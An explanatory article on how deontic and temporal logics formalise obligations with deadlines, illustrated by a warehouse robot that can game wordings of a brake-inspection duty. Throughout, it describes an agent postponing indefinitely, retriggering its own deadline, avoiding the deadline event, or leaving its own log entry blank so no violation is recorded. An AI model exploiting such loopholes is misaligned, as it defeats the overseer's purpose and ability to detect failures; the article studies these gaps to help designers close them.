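# Gaming deadline obligations: indefinite postponement and last-moment compliance

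## What a deadline obligation is and what it means to game one

A deadline obligation is a duty to bring something about before a stated time or event. For example, tenants must pay rent by the end of the month, and authors must submit a paper before the conference closes submissions. Designers of multi-agent systems (groups of interacting programs) write such duties precisely by combining deontic logic, which deals with obligation, permission and prohibition, and temporal logic, which deals with what holds at each point in a sequence of states. Software can then check whether an agent has complied.

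An obligation can be worded precisely and still fail to achieve its purpose. An agent that picks whatever behaviour earns the most reward has no reason to do more than the wording requires, and some wordings require very little.

Take a warehouse robot. Each step of hauling earns it 10. At some point it must spend one step inspecting its brakes, which earns 0. Rewards lose 1% of their value for each step of delay, i.e., the discount factor γ is 0.99. The duty exists because worn brakes can injure someone, but injuries do not enter the reward. The owner could word the duty in at least four ways:

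- Inspect the brakes eventually. The robot can haul forever, since at every step it could still inspect later.
- Inspect the brakes within 30 steps, counting from step 0, with step 30 the last that counts. The robot can haul up to step 29 and inspect at step 30, even if the brakes wore out at step 5.
- Inspect the brakes before the next heavy load. The robot can stick to light loads, so that the deadline never arrives and the inspection never happens.
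- Keep the brakes inspected until the shift ends. The robot can log off for one step, which ends the shift and the duty with it, and then go back to hauling.

### The parts of a norm

*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) deals with changing the rules of a multi-agent system while it runs. It represents a norm as four items: a condition that triggers it, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. Here, β is the trigger, ρ is the required condition and δ is the deadline condition. Once β occurs, the norm stays in force until the agent obeys or violates it, or δ arrives.

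A deadline can be an event as well as a clock time. *Meeting the Deadline*, by Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, describes it as "simply a condition true at some point in time", which covers both step 30 and the next heavy load. Some systems also allow obligations with no deadline. In *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025), an obligation has a start time and a deadline, and the deadline is written as ∞ when there is none. The robot's duty, as first worded, has no deadline.

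Whether an agent has complied can depend on who brings about the required condition. Dignum and colleagues give the case of someone who must write a paper's introduction but doesn't, until a co-author gets tired of waiting and writes it. If the duty only requires that an introduction exist, the first person has complied. If the duty is personal, the formula has to link ρ to the agent, for example with an operator meaning "agent a sees to it that ρ". Likewise, a technician's inspection discharges the robot's duty only if that duty is not personal.

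*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) defines violation for finite records of behaviour. An agent violates a conditional obligation when β holds at some step, δ holds at that step or a later one, and ρ does not hold at either step or at any step between them. Under this definition, an agent has not violated the obligation until δ holds.

The sanction is the consequence of a violation, such as a fine. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) adds a mechanism for detecting violations and a repair that makes up for them, both of which matter once an agent has an incentive to cheat. The alternative to sanctioning is regimentation, which makes violations impossible. If a robot reached step 30 without having inspected, regimentation would allow it only to inspect at that step, while sanctioning would let it carry on hauling and take the penalty.

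### Defining obligation by its violation

The logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed to define obligation through what happens when the agent fails to meet it. In symbols:

O ρ = □(¬ρ → V)

Here O means "it is obligatory that", □ means "necessarily", ¬ means "not", and V is a constant that stands for "a violation has occurred". So inspecting the brakes is obligatory if not inspecting them necessarily brings about a violation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, Anderson at first read the constant as "the sanction has been invoked" or as liability to a sanction. He also added the axiom ¬□V, which means that violation is never inevitable. Stig Kanger independently reached an equivalent definition. He used a constant for "all normative demands are met" and defined the obligatory as whatever that constant necessitates.

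The definition oddly makes ρ obligatory whenever ρ cannot fail to be true, because ¬ρ then never occurs and the implication holds trivially. No behaviour could violate such a duty, which makes it a void obligation. Dignum and colleagues note that a duty whose deadline never occurs may be void in this way. Anderson later tightened the link between failure and violation. Lokhorst (2008) explains in *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* that the 1967 version uses relevant implication, a stricter "if … then" in which the first part has to bear on the second.

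Philosophers dispute whether any of this explains what an obligation is. If V means that someone has broken an obligation, the definition looks circular. If V means liability to punishment, the definition seems to leave out duties that nobody has the right to enforce. The dispute matters less for a warehouse, where V can be a flag that the monitoring software sets. But what counts as a violation then depends on when the software sets the flag, and several of the tricks above keep V false while the brakes go uninspected.

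### Temporal operators

Anderson's formula does not represent time. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs, evaluates a formula along a single infinite sequence of states. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) represents a run that stops as an infinite sequence by repeating its final state forever.

Suppose the robot hauls light loads at steps 0, 1 and 2, inspects its brakes at step 3 (ρ), hauls a heavy load at step 4 (δ), and parks at step 5, where it stays. The table gives the value of one formula per operator, evaluated from each step onwards.

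| Operator | Formula and reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next | X ρ: it inspects at the next step | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Eventually | F ρ: it inspects now or later | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Always | G ¬δ: no heavy load from now on | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Strong until | ¬δ U ρ: no heavy load until it inspects, and it does inspect | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
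| Weak until | ¬δ W ρ: the same, but it may never inspect if no heavy load ever comes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Release | ρ R ¬δ: no heavy load up to and including the step at which it inspects, or none ever | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Strong and weak until give different results in the last column. From step 5 on, the robot never inspects again and never hauls a heavy load. Strong until fails because it requires an inspection. Weak until holds because the robot hauls no heavy load, so an owner who writes "no heavy load before an inspection" with W permits a robot that never inspects.

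Weak until (W) and release agree throughout this table, but they differ in what they require at the step where the condition changes. At step 0, "light loads until inspection" is true with W because the robot hauls light loads at every step before step 3. The corresponding release formula is false because it also requires the robot to haul a light load at step 3, while inspecting.

*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) considers the natural way to express obligations with these operators. An achievement obligation, a duty to make ρ true at least once, becomes F ρ. A maintenance obligation, a duty to keep ρ true at every step, becomes G ρ, or an until formula if the duty lasts only for an interval. But people can violate an obligation without making the system that contains it inconsistent, whereas G ρ and ¬ρ at the same step are a contradiction. A rule that starts "if the robot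 must always keep ρ true and ρ is now false" can therefore never apply, so it cannot trigger a sanction. A separate violation constant like Anderson's avoids this problem.

Governatori also constructs a case where the formulas give the wrong result. A fictional privacy act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but a violator can compensate by destroying the data unread. The act also forbids collecting medical information, unless the collector has permission to collect personal information. A company with no court order collects both kinds and then destroys the personal data. Governatori consulted about a dozen legal professionals, who all judged the medical collection illegal. Under the LTL version of the act, however, the company complies. The medical rule becomes "if the company never collects personal information, it never collects medical information", and the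 company satisfies this vacuously, meaning only because the "if" part is false. Governatori grants that the result counts against one formalization and does not prove that LTL could never represent the act.

An LTL formula describes one run at a time, but some questions also depend on what other runs are possible. Computation tree logic (CTL) treats the future as a tree that branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. Each temporal operator is paired with a quantifier over branches: A for every future, E for at least one. AF ρ means that the robot inspects at some point in every future, and EF ρ means that it does so in at least one. AG EF ρ means that an inspection always remains possible. This does not guarantee an inspection, because the formula holds in any warehouse where the inspection bay stays open, even if the robot in fact hauls forever. *Designing a Deontic Logic of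 Deadlines* (Broersen, Dignum and colleagues, 2004) combines deontic logic with CTL in its deadline operator.

### Safety and liveness

Only some requirements have an identifiable moment of failure. Alpern and Schneider formalized this distinction, treating a requirement P as the set of infinite runs that satisfy it.

P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning in which something bad happens that cannot be undone, so no continuation of that beginning is in P. In symbols, if σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every infinite continuation β, where σᵢ is the first i states of σ.

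P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some infinite continuation β with αβ ∈ P. The good thing can still happen no matter how long it has failed to, a point Alpern and Schneider illustrate with a footnote quoting Cicero, "While there's life there's hope."

"Inspect eventually" is a liveness property, because however long the robot has put off the inspection, it can still do it later. "Inspect within 30 steps" is a safety property, because a run that passes step 30 without an inspection has violated it irreparably. "Keep the brakes inspected until the shift ends" is also a safety property if the shift may go on forever, since any lapse violates it immediately. The rule that the robot carries no heavy load until an inspection is a safety property if "until" is weak. If "until" is strong, the rule also requires that an inspection eventually comes, which makes it the intersection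 of a safety property and a liveness property, but neither one itself. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Adding a time limit thus changes the kind of duty as well as its strictness. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observes that a response "eventually" is a classic liveness property, while a response within a fixed time behaves much more like safety, and attributes the difference to the fact that time keeps moving. Step 30 arrives whatever the robot does, which is not true of the next heavy load. According to *From Liveness to Promptness*, designers tend to read F ρ ("eventually ρ") as shorthand for F^≤k ρ ("ρ within k steps") for some unspecified k, although the formula contains no such bound.

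### Rewards and policies

The logic defines which runs comply, but the run the robot produces depends on its reward. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

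A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The discounted return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected discounted return. A robot that hauls forever has a return of 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000. If it inspects once, at step 0, and then hauls forever, its return is 990. The optimal policy therefore never inspects when the reward doesn't include the duty to do so, even though inspecting once would lower the return by only 1%.

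The state must contain whatever the duty depends on. If it leaves out the step count, a policy that sees only the state cannot tell step 3 from step 30, so the robot cannot time its inspection to the deadline. Designers who attach norms to learning agents therefore have to track progress toward meeting the norm somewhere. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) let an authority write its requirements in a version of LTL for finite runs, over features of the world that can differ from those the agent uses. The agent then learns to pursue its own goals while conforming to the requirements as far as possible. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) modify the technique so that the agent minimizes penalties for violations instead of maximizing rewards for compliance.

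### Gaming, open violation and using the time allowed

An agent games a deadline obligation when it exploits the wording, or the penalty for breaking it, in a way that defeats the obligation's purpose. This requires no intent to deceive. A policy that hauls forever under "inspect eventually" may simply have the highest return. Gaming does require a purpose that someone can state separately from the formula, because the mismatch cannot be seen from the formula alone. Here the purpose is to ensure that the brakes are checked before wear makes them dangerous.

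Open violation is different because the monitor can detect it. If the robot is still hauling at step 31 and has not inspected, V becomes true and the owner can respond, so the wording works as intended even though the robot has not complied. It is harder to classify a robot that misses the deadline because the fine costs less than the inspection. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the fine is for. Governatori describes compensatory obligations, where an agent that breaks the first duty but fulfils the second remains within the law, though in a less ideal position than if it had complied from the start. The owner has no complaint if the fine was meant as a price for extra hauling time, but does if it was meant to keep dangerous brakes off the floor.

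A robot with a 30-step deadline can wait until step 30 to inspect its brakes without gaming the deadline, if the brakes are reliably sound for that long. Waiting becomes gaming when the owner chose step 30 as an outer limit in case the robot was held up, and expected it to inspect the brakes as soon as it was free. The run is the same in both cases, and it satisfies F^≤30 ρ.

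## How deontic logic defines an obligation with a deadline

The formula F^≤30 ρ is true whether a robot inspects its brakes because it must or out of habit. It describes a run but not whether the robot had a duty. Deontic logicians therefore looked for an operator that expresses the duty itself, so that software can determine when the duty is in force and when the agent has broken it.

### The early work and the trouble with dense time

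Deontic dynamic logic, which attaches obligations to actions, could at first express only obligations to act immediately. Frank Dignum began adding time to it in 1996 with Weigand and Verharen, then continued with Ruurd Kuiper. *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines* (Dignum and Kuiper, 1997) starts from the agenda that a software agent monitors to decide what to do next. An obligation on the agenda can start at a certain time or event. The agent must then act immediately, as soon as possible, before a deadline, or periodically.

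These kinds of obligation differ in how long they let the robot delay an inspection. If it must inspect immediately, it can't delay at all. If it must inspect as soon as possible, it can keep hauling only while the inspection bay is occupied. If it must inspect before the next heavy load, it can choose any moment up to then, and a periodic duty gives it that choice again every period.

Deadlines are easier to define when time moves in discrete steps, because a duty to act immediately is then a duty to act at the next step. In dense time, there is another moment between any two moments, so no moment comes next. "As soon as possible" has a similar problem. If the bay is free at every moment after noon but not at noon itself, there is no earliest moment at which the robot could enter it. Dignum and Kuiper (1998), in *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic*,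 found that they could not reuse the discrete definitions, so they built a new framework on branching dense time in which they could again define every kind of deadline.

Continuous time also affects when a violation occurs. In the discrete logic of Dignum and colleagues, every achievement takes exactly one step. They point out that in continuous time an action needs a duration, so a violation can occur before the deadline, as soon as the agent can no longer meet it. If an inspection takes four minutes and the deadline is noon, a robot that is still hauling at 11:57 has already violated the obligation.

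In a formal model, a clock deadline may never arrive. Suppose the robot acts at 11:30, 11:45, 11:52:30 and so on, each time halving the time left before noon. The run contains infinitely many actions but never reaches noon. *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines* (Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, 2013) excludes such runs with a progress constraint, which requires that for every time t, the run contain a state later than t.

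A deadline can also move when its trigger repeats. Suppose people must leave a building within 10 minutes when an alarm rings. If the alarm keeps ringing, every moment of ringing could start a new 10 minutes. Designers can prevent this by declaring that the first application of the norm blocks later ones. They can instead declare that a later application cancels the earlier one, which suits a spoken announcement that someone repeats two minutes later. The choice matters if the robot can set off its own brake warning. If it has 30 steps from the latest warning, it can trigger a new one at step 29 and get another 30 steps.

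### The 2004 operator

Broersen and colleagues worked with discrete steps and gave the duty to achieve ρ before δ an operator of its own, O(ρ ≤ δ). They defined it in CTL, the branching-time logic, using a constant Viol that plays the part of Anderson's V. The truth condition is:

O(ρ ≤ δ) is the obligation to achieve ρ by the deadline δ. It holds at a state s if, on every path starting at s, the violation marker Viol holds at every step where δ holds and ρ has not held at that step or any earlier one.

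The same condition as a CTL formula is:

O(ρ ≤ δ) = ¬E(¬ρ U (δ ∧ ¬Viol))

The formula rules out any future in which δ arrives, the agent has not yet achieved ρ, and there is no violation. Unlike the ordinary strong until, the U here requires ¬ρ to hold at the step where δ arrives as well as at every step before it.

In the following diagram, the robot starts at s0 and has four possible futures. Each branch repeats its last state forever. As before, ρ is an inspection and δ is a heavy load.

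```
                 ┌── a1: inspects (ρ) ──── a2: heavy load (δ)
                 │
                 ├── b1: light load ────── b2: heavy load (δ, Viol)
s0: light load ──┤
                 ├── c1: light load
                 │
                 └── d1: inspects while taking on a heavy load (ρ, δ)
```

| State | O(ρ ≤ δ) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | true | δ arrives without ρ only on branch b, where Viol holds |
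| a1 | true | ρ already holds |
| a2 | false | δ holds, but neither ρ nor Viol does |
| b1 | true | δ arrives without ρ, and Viol holds when it does |
| b2 | true | δ holds without ρ, and so does Viol |
| c1 | true | δ never arrives |
| d1 | true | ρ holds at the same step as δ |

At a2 the robot no longer owes an inspection, since it has already done one.

Now suppose the monitoring software fails to set Viol at b2. Branch b then has the form that the formula rules out, so O(ρ ≤ δ) is false at s0. By this definition the robot never had the duty, although we would expect it to have had the duty and broken it undetected. The operator O therefore works only if the monitor is reliable, and an owner whose monitor has gaps cannot use O to describe what the robot was obliged to do.

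### A duty about the future and a duty that lasts

Suppose that on Monday the owner orders the robot to inspect its brakes by Friday. Deontic logic can represent this as an obligation that holds on Monday and whose content is "an inspection by Friday". Only the content refers to later days, so the logic needs a further principle to determine whether the robot still has an obligation on Wednesday. Alternatively, the obligation itself can persist, so that it also holds on Tuesday and Wednesday.

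It follows from the definition of O(ρ ≤ δ) that the obligation persists at least until ρ or δ, whichever comes first. Suppose it holds at s, where ρ is false, and the robot moves to a next state t. Take any path from t on which δ arrives without ρ. Adding s to the start of that path gives a path from s on which δ also arrives without ρ. Since the obligation holds at s, Viol must hold when δ arrives. O(ρ ≤ δ) therefore holds at t too, and the same argument applies at the next state.

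A missed deadline does not end the obligation. Dignum and colleagues note this about a version of the operator with named agents, and the table shows it at b2. If the robot keeps hauling heavy loads without an inspection, Viol must hold at each one.

### What the operator leaves to the agent

O(ρ ≤ δ) does not require the robot to carry out the inspection at any particular step before δ arrives. The robot can postpone it at each of these steps without violating the obligation, which stays in force.

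That choice includes the step at which δ arrives, as d1 shows. If δ is "it is step 30", an inspection at step 30 complies. In the version with named agents, Dignum and colleagues write E_a ρ for "agent a sees to it that ρ", which takes one step to produce ρ. For the inspection to happen at step 30, the robot must commit to it by step 29. If δ is already true when the duty begins, the agent has no time to act, so a violation is inevitable even if ρ is true by accident. Under the impersonal operator, however, ρ at that step counts as compliance.

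The operator also allows duties that look contradictory. O(p ≤ δ) and O(¬p ≤ δ) can hold together, whereas in standard deontic logic nobody can be obliged both to make p true and to make it false. An agent can meet both duties by making p true at one step and false at another. One of the two is already true at the outset, so the agent only has to bring about the other. Suppose the robot must have its safety guard on at some point before the heavy load, and off at some point before the heavy load so that someone can clean it. The robot meets both duties if it puts the guard on, takes it off for cleaning and then lifts the load with the guard still off. An owner who wants the guard on during the lift needs a maintenance duty.

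For the same reason, two deadline duties do not imply a duty to achieve both conditions at once. A robot that must have its guard on before δ and its wheels locked before δ can meet both duties by putting the guard on, taking it off, and then locking its wheels.

A duty to achieve ρ before a deadline entails a duty to achieve anything that ρ implies before that deadline, so a robot that must inspect its front and rear brakes must also inspect its front brakes. It also entails a duty to achieve ρ before any rarer condition that holds only when the original deadline condition holds, and this second duty has fewer chances of being violated. For example, a duty to inspect before any load over 500 kg entails a duty to inspect before any load over 1,000 kg, because every load over 1,000 kg is also over 500 kg.

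### Void obligations

If the deadline condition δ is ⊥, which is never true, the "if" part of the truth condition never applies, so O(ρ ≤ ⊥) is true in every state for every ρ. The robot is then obliged to inspect its brakes before a deadline that never arrives, and also to do anything else before it, such as paint itself green.

Dignum and colleagues call such obligations void, because there is never a moment at which anyone evaluates non-compliance. They compare them to the obligation in standard deontic logic to bring about a tautology, which nobody can violate either. They also set out what else a logic could do with a deadline that never occurs:

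- It could rule the obligation out, so that ¬O(ρ ≤ ⊥) is always true.
- It could treat the deadline as badly defined and still require the agent to comply eventually, which they write as O(ρ ≤ ⊥) → AF ρ.

The requirement to comply eventually is closest to what an owner would want, but under its formula the robot cannot have this duty and break it. If the robot has even one future without an inspection, AF ρ is false, and so is the obligation. The owner wants a duty that the robot can break, with Viol set when it does. But inspecting eventually is a liveness property, so the monitor never reaches a step at which it can set Viol.

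The robot can bring about the same situation as a deadline of ⊥, even though nobody would write that deadline on purpose. At s0, its duty is not void, because branch b contains a violation. The robot makes the duty void by moving to c1, from which it can never reach a heavy load. It can also satisfy the duty vacuously without ever making it void, if it could take a heavy load at any step but never does so for as long as it runs.

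### Obligations that follow from behaviour

Broersen and colleagues found a different flaw in their operator, which makes ρ obligatory whenever an agent achieves ρ in time on every path. Suppose the robot's wheels squeak on every route to the heavy-load dock. A squeak then comes before the heavy load on every path, so the "if" part of the truth condition never applies. O(squeak ≤ δ) is therefore true, and the robot is obliged to squeak simply because it is going to.

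They traced the problem to modelling the obligation only through the conditions for violating it, and proposed considering the conditions for success too. A success operator requires that if δ first arrives at step j and the agent has achieved ρ by then, Viol is false at step j. Used alone, this operator has the opposite defect. If the robot never inspects on any path, the success condition never applies, so the operator makes inspection obligatory even though nobody would ever record a failure to inspect.

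A combined operator requires both conditions. When δ first arrives, Viol must be true if the agent has not achieved ρ and false if it has. Squeaking no longer guarantees an obligation to squeak, because Viol might be true at the dock for some other reason, which makes the operator false. But if the agent squeaks and Viol is false at the dock, the operator still makes squeaking obligatory, so it gives the wrong answer in a warehouse with no violations.

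The success operator and the combined operator do not affect indefinite postponement because, like the original operator, they only set conditions on what must be true if δ arrives. With ⊥ in place of δ, all three hold in every state. A robot that avoids heavy loads forever never reaches the step at which the extra condition would apply.

### Requiring the deadline to occur

In a second definition, Dignum and colleagues try to capture the causal link between failing to act and being in violation. On every path, δ must occur at some point, and Viol must be false until then. If the agent acts in time, Viol must stay false forever afterwards; otherwise it must become true at δ and stay true forever. Under this definition, O(ρ ≤ ⊥) is false, which rules out void obligations of that form.

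The second definition gives no duty to any robot that can avoid heavy loads. In the diagram, branch c contains no heavy load, so δ does not occur on every path, and the robot at s0 has no obligation, whichever branch it takes. Even if it goes on to haul a heavy load without inspecting, it has not broken a duty to inspect. Under the first definition, the robot does have a duty but can escape it by never taking a heavy load.

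In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, Mellema and Frank Dignum also require δ to occur on every path, so their operator has the same gap. They mainly object that an earlier deadline logic mishandles repeated obligations. If acting on time means that Viol is false forever, a tenant who pays January's rent can never be in violation over February's. Dignum and colleagues had already suggested giving each obligation its own identifier, but noted that this would hide conflicts, such as one between a duty to pay a conference fee and a later ban on paying such fees. Mellema and Dignum instead record which norm an agent violated, by what conduct and when, which keeps repeated violations distinct. Their obligation operator still handles only one deadline at a time, so a tenant does not owe June's rent until May's deadline has passed or the tenant has paid for May.

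Whether void obligations are harmless depends on why the designer chose δ. Sometimes δ is the moment when someone needs ρ. If a conference never takes place, nobody needs the paper, so it doesn't matter that the author can never violate the duty to submit it. Likewise, if worn brakes were dangerous only under heavy loads, a robot that hauled only light loads would be safe without an inspection. The comparison with tautologies is fair in such cases.

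In other cases, δ stands in for a date. The owner expects a heavy load about once a day and writes "before the next heavy load" as a convenient way to get a daily inspection. If worn brakes can also injure someone under a light load, the inspections are still needed when the heavy loads stop. An owner who relies on O(ρ ≤ δ) here can correctly verify that the formula is true and that Viol never occurs, and still have a robot with dangerous brakes. The owner also needs to check AF δ, which is true when the deadline arrives in every future. That check fails at s0 because the deadline never arrives on branch c.

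*Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) closes this gap for finite records with its Final Deadline assumption, which counts the last state of a record as δ whatever that state contains. Without this assumption, an obligation's status might still be unknown when the record ends. Under the assumption, a robot that hauled light loads all shift and never inspected would be in violation when the shift log closed. But the assumption also puts a robot in violation if nobody needed its inspection, and it does not help with a run that never ends.

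### Deadlines in recent logics

Logicians still disagree about how to represent deadlines. Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, reject the until and release operators for obligations whose deadlines may never arrive. They also avoid treating the deadline as part of an obligation's content, because a duty to pay by January would then entail a duty to pay by any later date. One payment would fulfil many duties that nobody had imposed, and nobody could count the duties an agent had fulfilled or violated. The 2004 operator has the same entailment.

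Their alternative is a "repeater", a rule that copies itself from each step to the next until a stopping condition holds or another rule cancels it. For an achievement duty, the rule is:

(δ ∨ ρ) → Oρ

The rule only copies itself until one of the stopping conditions, δ or ρ, holds. When the robot inspects at a1, the rule produces an obligation to inspect, which the robot fulfils at that same step. At b2, the heavy load produces the obligation and the robot violates it. The obligation therefore appears at a single step, where it is either fulfilled or violated.

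On branch c, the repeater copies itself forever and never produces an obligation, so the robot can still postpone the inspection indefinitely. The 2004 operator is true both at a1, where the robot has done its duty, and at c1, where it never will. A running repeater, by contrast, shows that the duty is pending, and an owner could count how many steps it has run.

A violation in this logic also requires explicit evidence that ρ is false. If the record for b2 does not show whether the robot inspected, the logic derives an obligation but neither a fulfilment nor a violation. An agent that controls its own log could therefore prevent the logic from deriving a violation by leaving the entry blank.

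Soldà and colleagues also give an example in which waiting creates a conflict of duties. People who test positive for a disease must quarantine until they test negative. If they test positive while in quarantine, they must report their quarantine before they test negative. While they are violating the quarantine, they must not report that they are in it. Someone who puts off the report, leaves quarantine and then reaches the deadline must therefore both report and not report. Reporting promptly avoids this conflict. The logic allows the dilemma as long as the record shows what the person did, because one of the two norms then counts as violated.

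Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, use several temporal operators to express deadlines. In their STIT ("sees to it that") notation, [a]ρ means that agent a's action guarantees ρ. They express a fixed date by repeating the next-step operator X. For a promise with no date, they use F O_a[a]ρ, which means that at some step the agent will have a duty to see to ρ at that step. Such a promise can fail on a complete run, because the duty arises at a definite step and the agent may not act then. Someone watching the run unfold cannot tell which step that is, so the agent can always say that it has not come yet.

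Rong and Ding suggest the until operator for obligations that last up to some event, such as paying interest on a loan every year until the borrower repays it. Their until is strong, meaning that the event must eventually happen, so the formula is false on any run where the borrower never repays, even though the lender most needs the obligation to hold in that case.

Other systems attach clock times to obligations. In *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star*, a doctor must sign a patient's diagnosis report within 12 hours of the end of the hospital stay. Once the stay ends, the doctor cannot postpone the deadline. A rule may leave out the start time or the deadline, but not both. If it gives only a start time, the doctor is never late, however long the report goes unsigned.

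## Achievement, maintenance and punctual duties

*Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes achievement obligations from maintenance obligations. Paying an invoice within 30 days is an achievement obligation, which the customer has to meet only once, while keeping a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account is a maintenance obligation, which the customer has to meet on every one of those days. The paper represents duties as defeasible rules, which hold unless another rule overrides them, to distinguish exceptions from violations.

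They also classify a rule by whether it imposes an obligation or grants a permission, whether it carries an explicit sanction, and whether the duty outlasts the deadline. That gives 16 combinations, of which nine make sense. For example, a maintenance duty cannot outlast its deadline, because the deadline ends it. An achievement duty may continue after the deadline, as when a customer still owes the money on a late invoice, or it may lapse, as when a wedding cake has not arrived by the wedding.

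*On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) examines a contract for a marina berth that contains both achievement and maintenance duties. The renter must pay within 10 weekdays of receiving the invoice, and the marina must keep other yachts out of the berth from April to November. Some clauses could be formalised in several ways, with different legal meanings.

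The 2007 classification has no separate type for duties that an agent must fulfil immediately, although its notation allows a duty to hold at a single instant. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) adds punctual obligations as a separate type. The paper describes Regorous, a program that checks whether a company's procedures can break the rules that apply to them. Regorous generates the possible sequences of tasks and determines for each task which duties are in force and whether the company has fulfilled or violated them.

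Governatori tested it on the complaint-handling section of an Australian telecommunications code. A supplier must acknowledge a complaint immediately if the customer makes it in person or by phone (punctual), but has two working days if it comes by email (achievement). While a complaint about a disputed amount is unresolved and under investigation, the supplier must not take credit management action over that amount (maintenance). The section contains 90 distinct achievement obligations, 11 maintenance obligations and 5 punctual ones, so most of its duties leave the timing to the supplier. The program took about 40 seconds on a laptop to check the largest of six processes, which had 41 tasks. It also found genuine problems that the company's analysts had not known about.

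### The three types side by side

An inspection takes one step, so it is a poor example of something to maintain. Suppose instead that the robot has a speed limiter that lets it stop safely even with worn brakes. The trigger β is a brake warning, the required condition ρ is that the limiter is on, and δ is the arrival of a technician.

| Type | In force | What fulfils it | What violates it | Violation specification |
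|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | only at the step where β holds | ρ at that step | no ρ at that step | F(β ∧ ¬ρ) |
| Achievement | from β until ρ or δ | ρ at least once before δ | δ arrives with no ρ since β | F(β ∧ (¬ρ U δ)) |
| Maintenance | from β up to and including δ | ρ at every one of those steps | any one of those steps without ρ | F(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬ρ)) |

The table leaves out achievement duties that stay in force after a missed deadline. The formulas come from Neufeld and colleagues, who obtained each one by negating a formula for compliance. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler use the same three formulas to penalize agents learning to play Pac-Man.

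Now suppose the warning comes on at step 1 and the technician arrives at step 4. The next table compares four runs.

| Run | Limiter on at | Punctual | Achievement | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | step 3 only | violated | complied | violated |
| B | step 1 only | complied | complied | violated |
| C | steps 1 to 4 | complied | complied | complied |
| D | step 4 onwards | violated | violated | violated |

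In run A, the limiter is off when the warning comes on, so β ∧ ¬ρ is true at step 1 and the robot violates the punctual duty. It also violates the maintenance duty at that step, because ¬δ U ¬ρ is true as soon as ρ is false. But it complies with the achievement duty, because ¬ρ U δ would be true at step 1 only if the limiter stayed off at steps 1, 2 and 3, and it is on at step 3.

Any robot that complies with the maintenance duty also complies with the punctual duty, since it must have the limiter on when the warning appears. A robot that complies with the punctual duty also complies with the achievement duty, unless the technician is already there when the warning appears. A monitor can report a violation of the punctual duty at the warning and a violation of the maintenance duty at the first lapse, but it can't report a violation of the achievement duty until the technician arrives.

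### When the robot acts at the deadline itself

In run D, the limiter comes on at the same step as the technician arrives. This is a violation under the achievement formula, because until requires ¬ρ only at the steps before δ. The limiter was off at all of those steps, so what happens at step 4 makes no difference. The same run would comply under the 2004 operator, O(ρ ≤ δ).

The formulas differ because δ can mean either the last step that counts or the first step that is too late. In Governatori and colleagues' invoice example, payment ends the duty from the following day, and a violation occurs if the duty is still in force on day 31. The customer can therefore pay on time as late as day 30, so their δ is the first late day. For Governatori, by contrast, an agent violates an achievement duty only if ρ is false at every step in the period, including the last. Soldà and colleagues likewise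 treat the deadline step as the last chance to comply.

An owner who writes δ as "it is step 30" and uses the violation formula therefore sets the deadline one step earlier than intended. The owner can fix this by writing "it is step 31", or by changing the formula to F(β ∧ (¬ρ U (δ ∧ ¬ρ))), so that a robot acting at the deadline step commits no violation.

The stricter formula may be better when δ is an event. If the robot must inspect its brakes before lifting a heavy load, an inspection during the lift comes too late. But if β and δ occur at the same step, the stricter formula puts the robot in violation whatever it does, because ¬ρ U δ is true immediately. This would happen if a brake warning came on during a heavy lift.

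The maintenance formula requires ρ at δ as well as before it, so the limiter must still be on when the technician arrives at step 4. The achievement duty, by contrast, must be met before step 4.

### Rewriting maintenance as achievement

Broersen, in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, shows that a logic of deadlines doesn't need a separate operator for maintenance. ATL, or alternating-time temporal logic, describes what groups of agents can bring about whatever everyone else does. In Broersen's version, a group is obliged to achieve ρ before δ if it has no strategy that reaches δ without ρ and also avoids some negative condition, such as a fine. A duty to keep φ true until ψ is then defined as follows:

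keep φ until ψ = achieve ψ before ¬φ

The robot's duty to keep its limiter on until the technician arrives can be restated as a duty to have the technician arrive before the limiter turns off. Both versions identify the same failure, though the second sounds odd. In run B, the limiter turns off at step 2 before any technician has come, so the robot violates both versions at that step. In run C, the technician arrives while the limiter is still on, so the robot complies with both.

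The violation formulas are related in the same way. Replacing ρ with δ and δ with ¬ρ in the achievement formula, F(β ∧ (¬ρ U δ)), gives the maintenance formula, F(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬ρ)).

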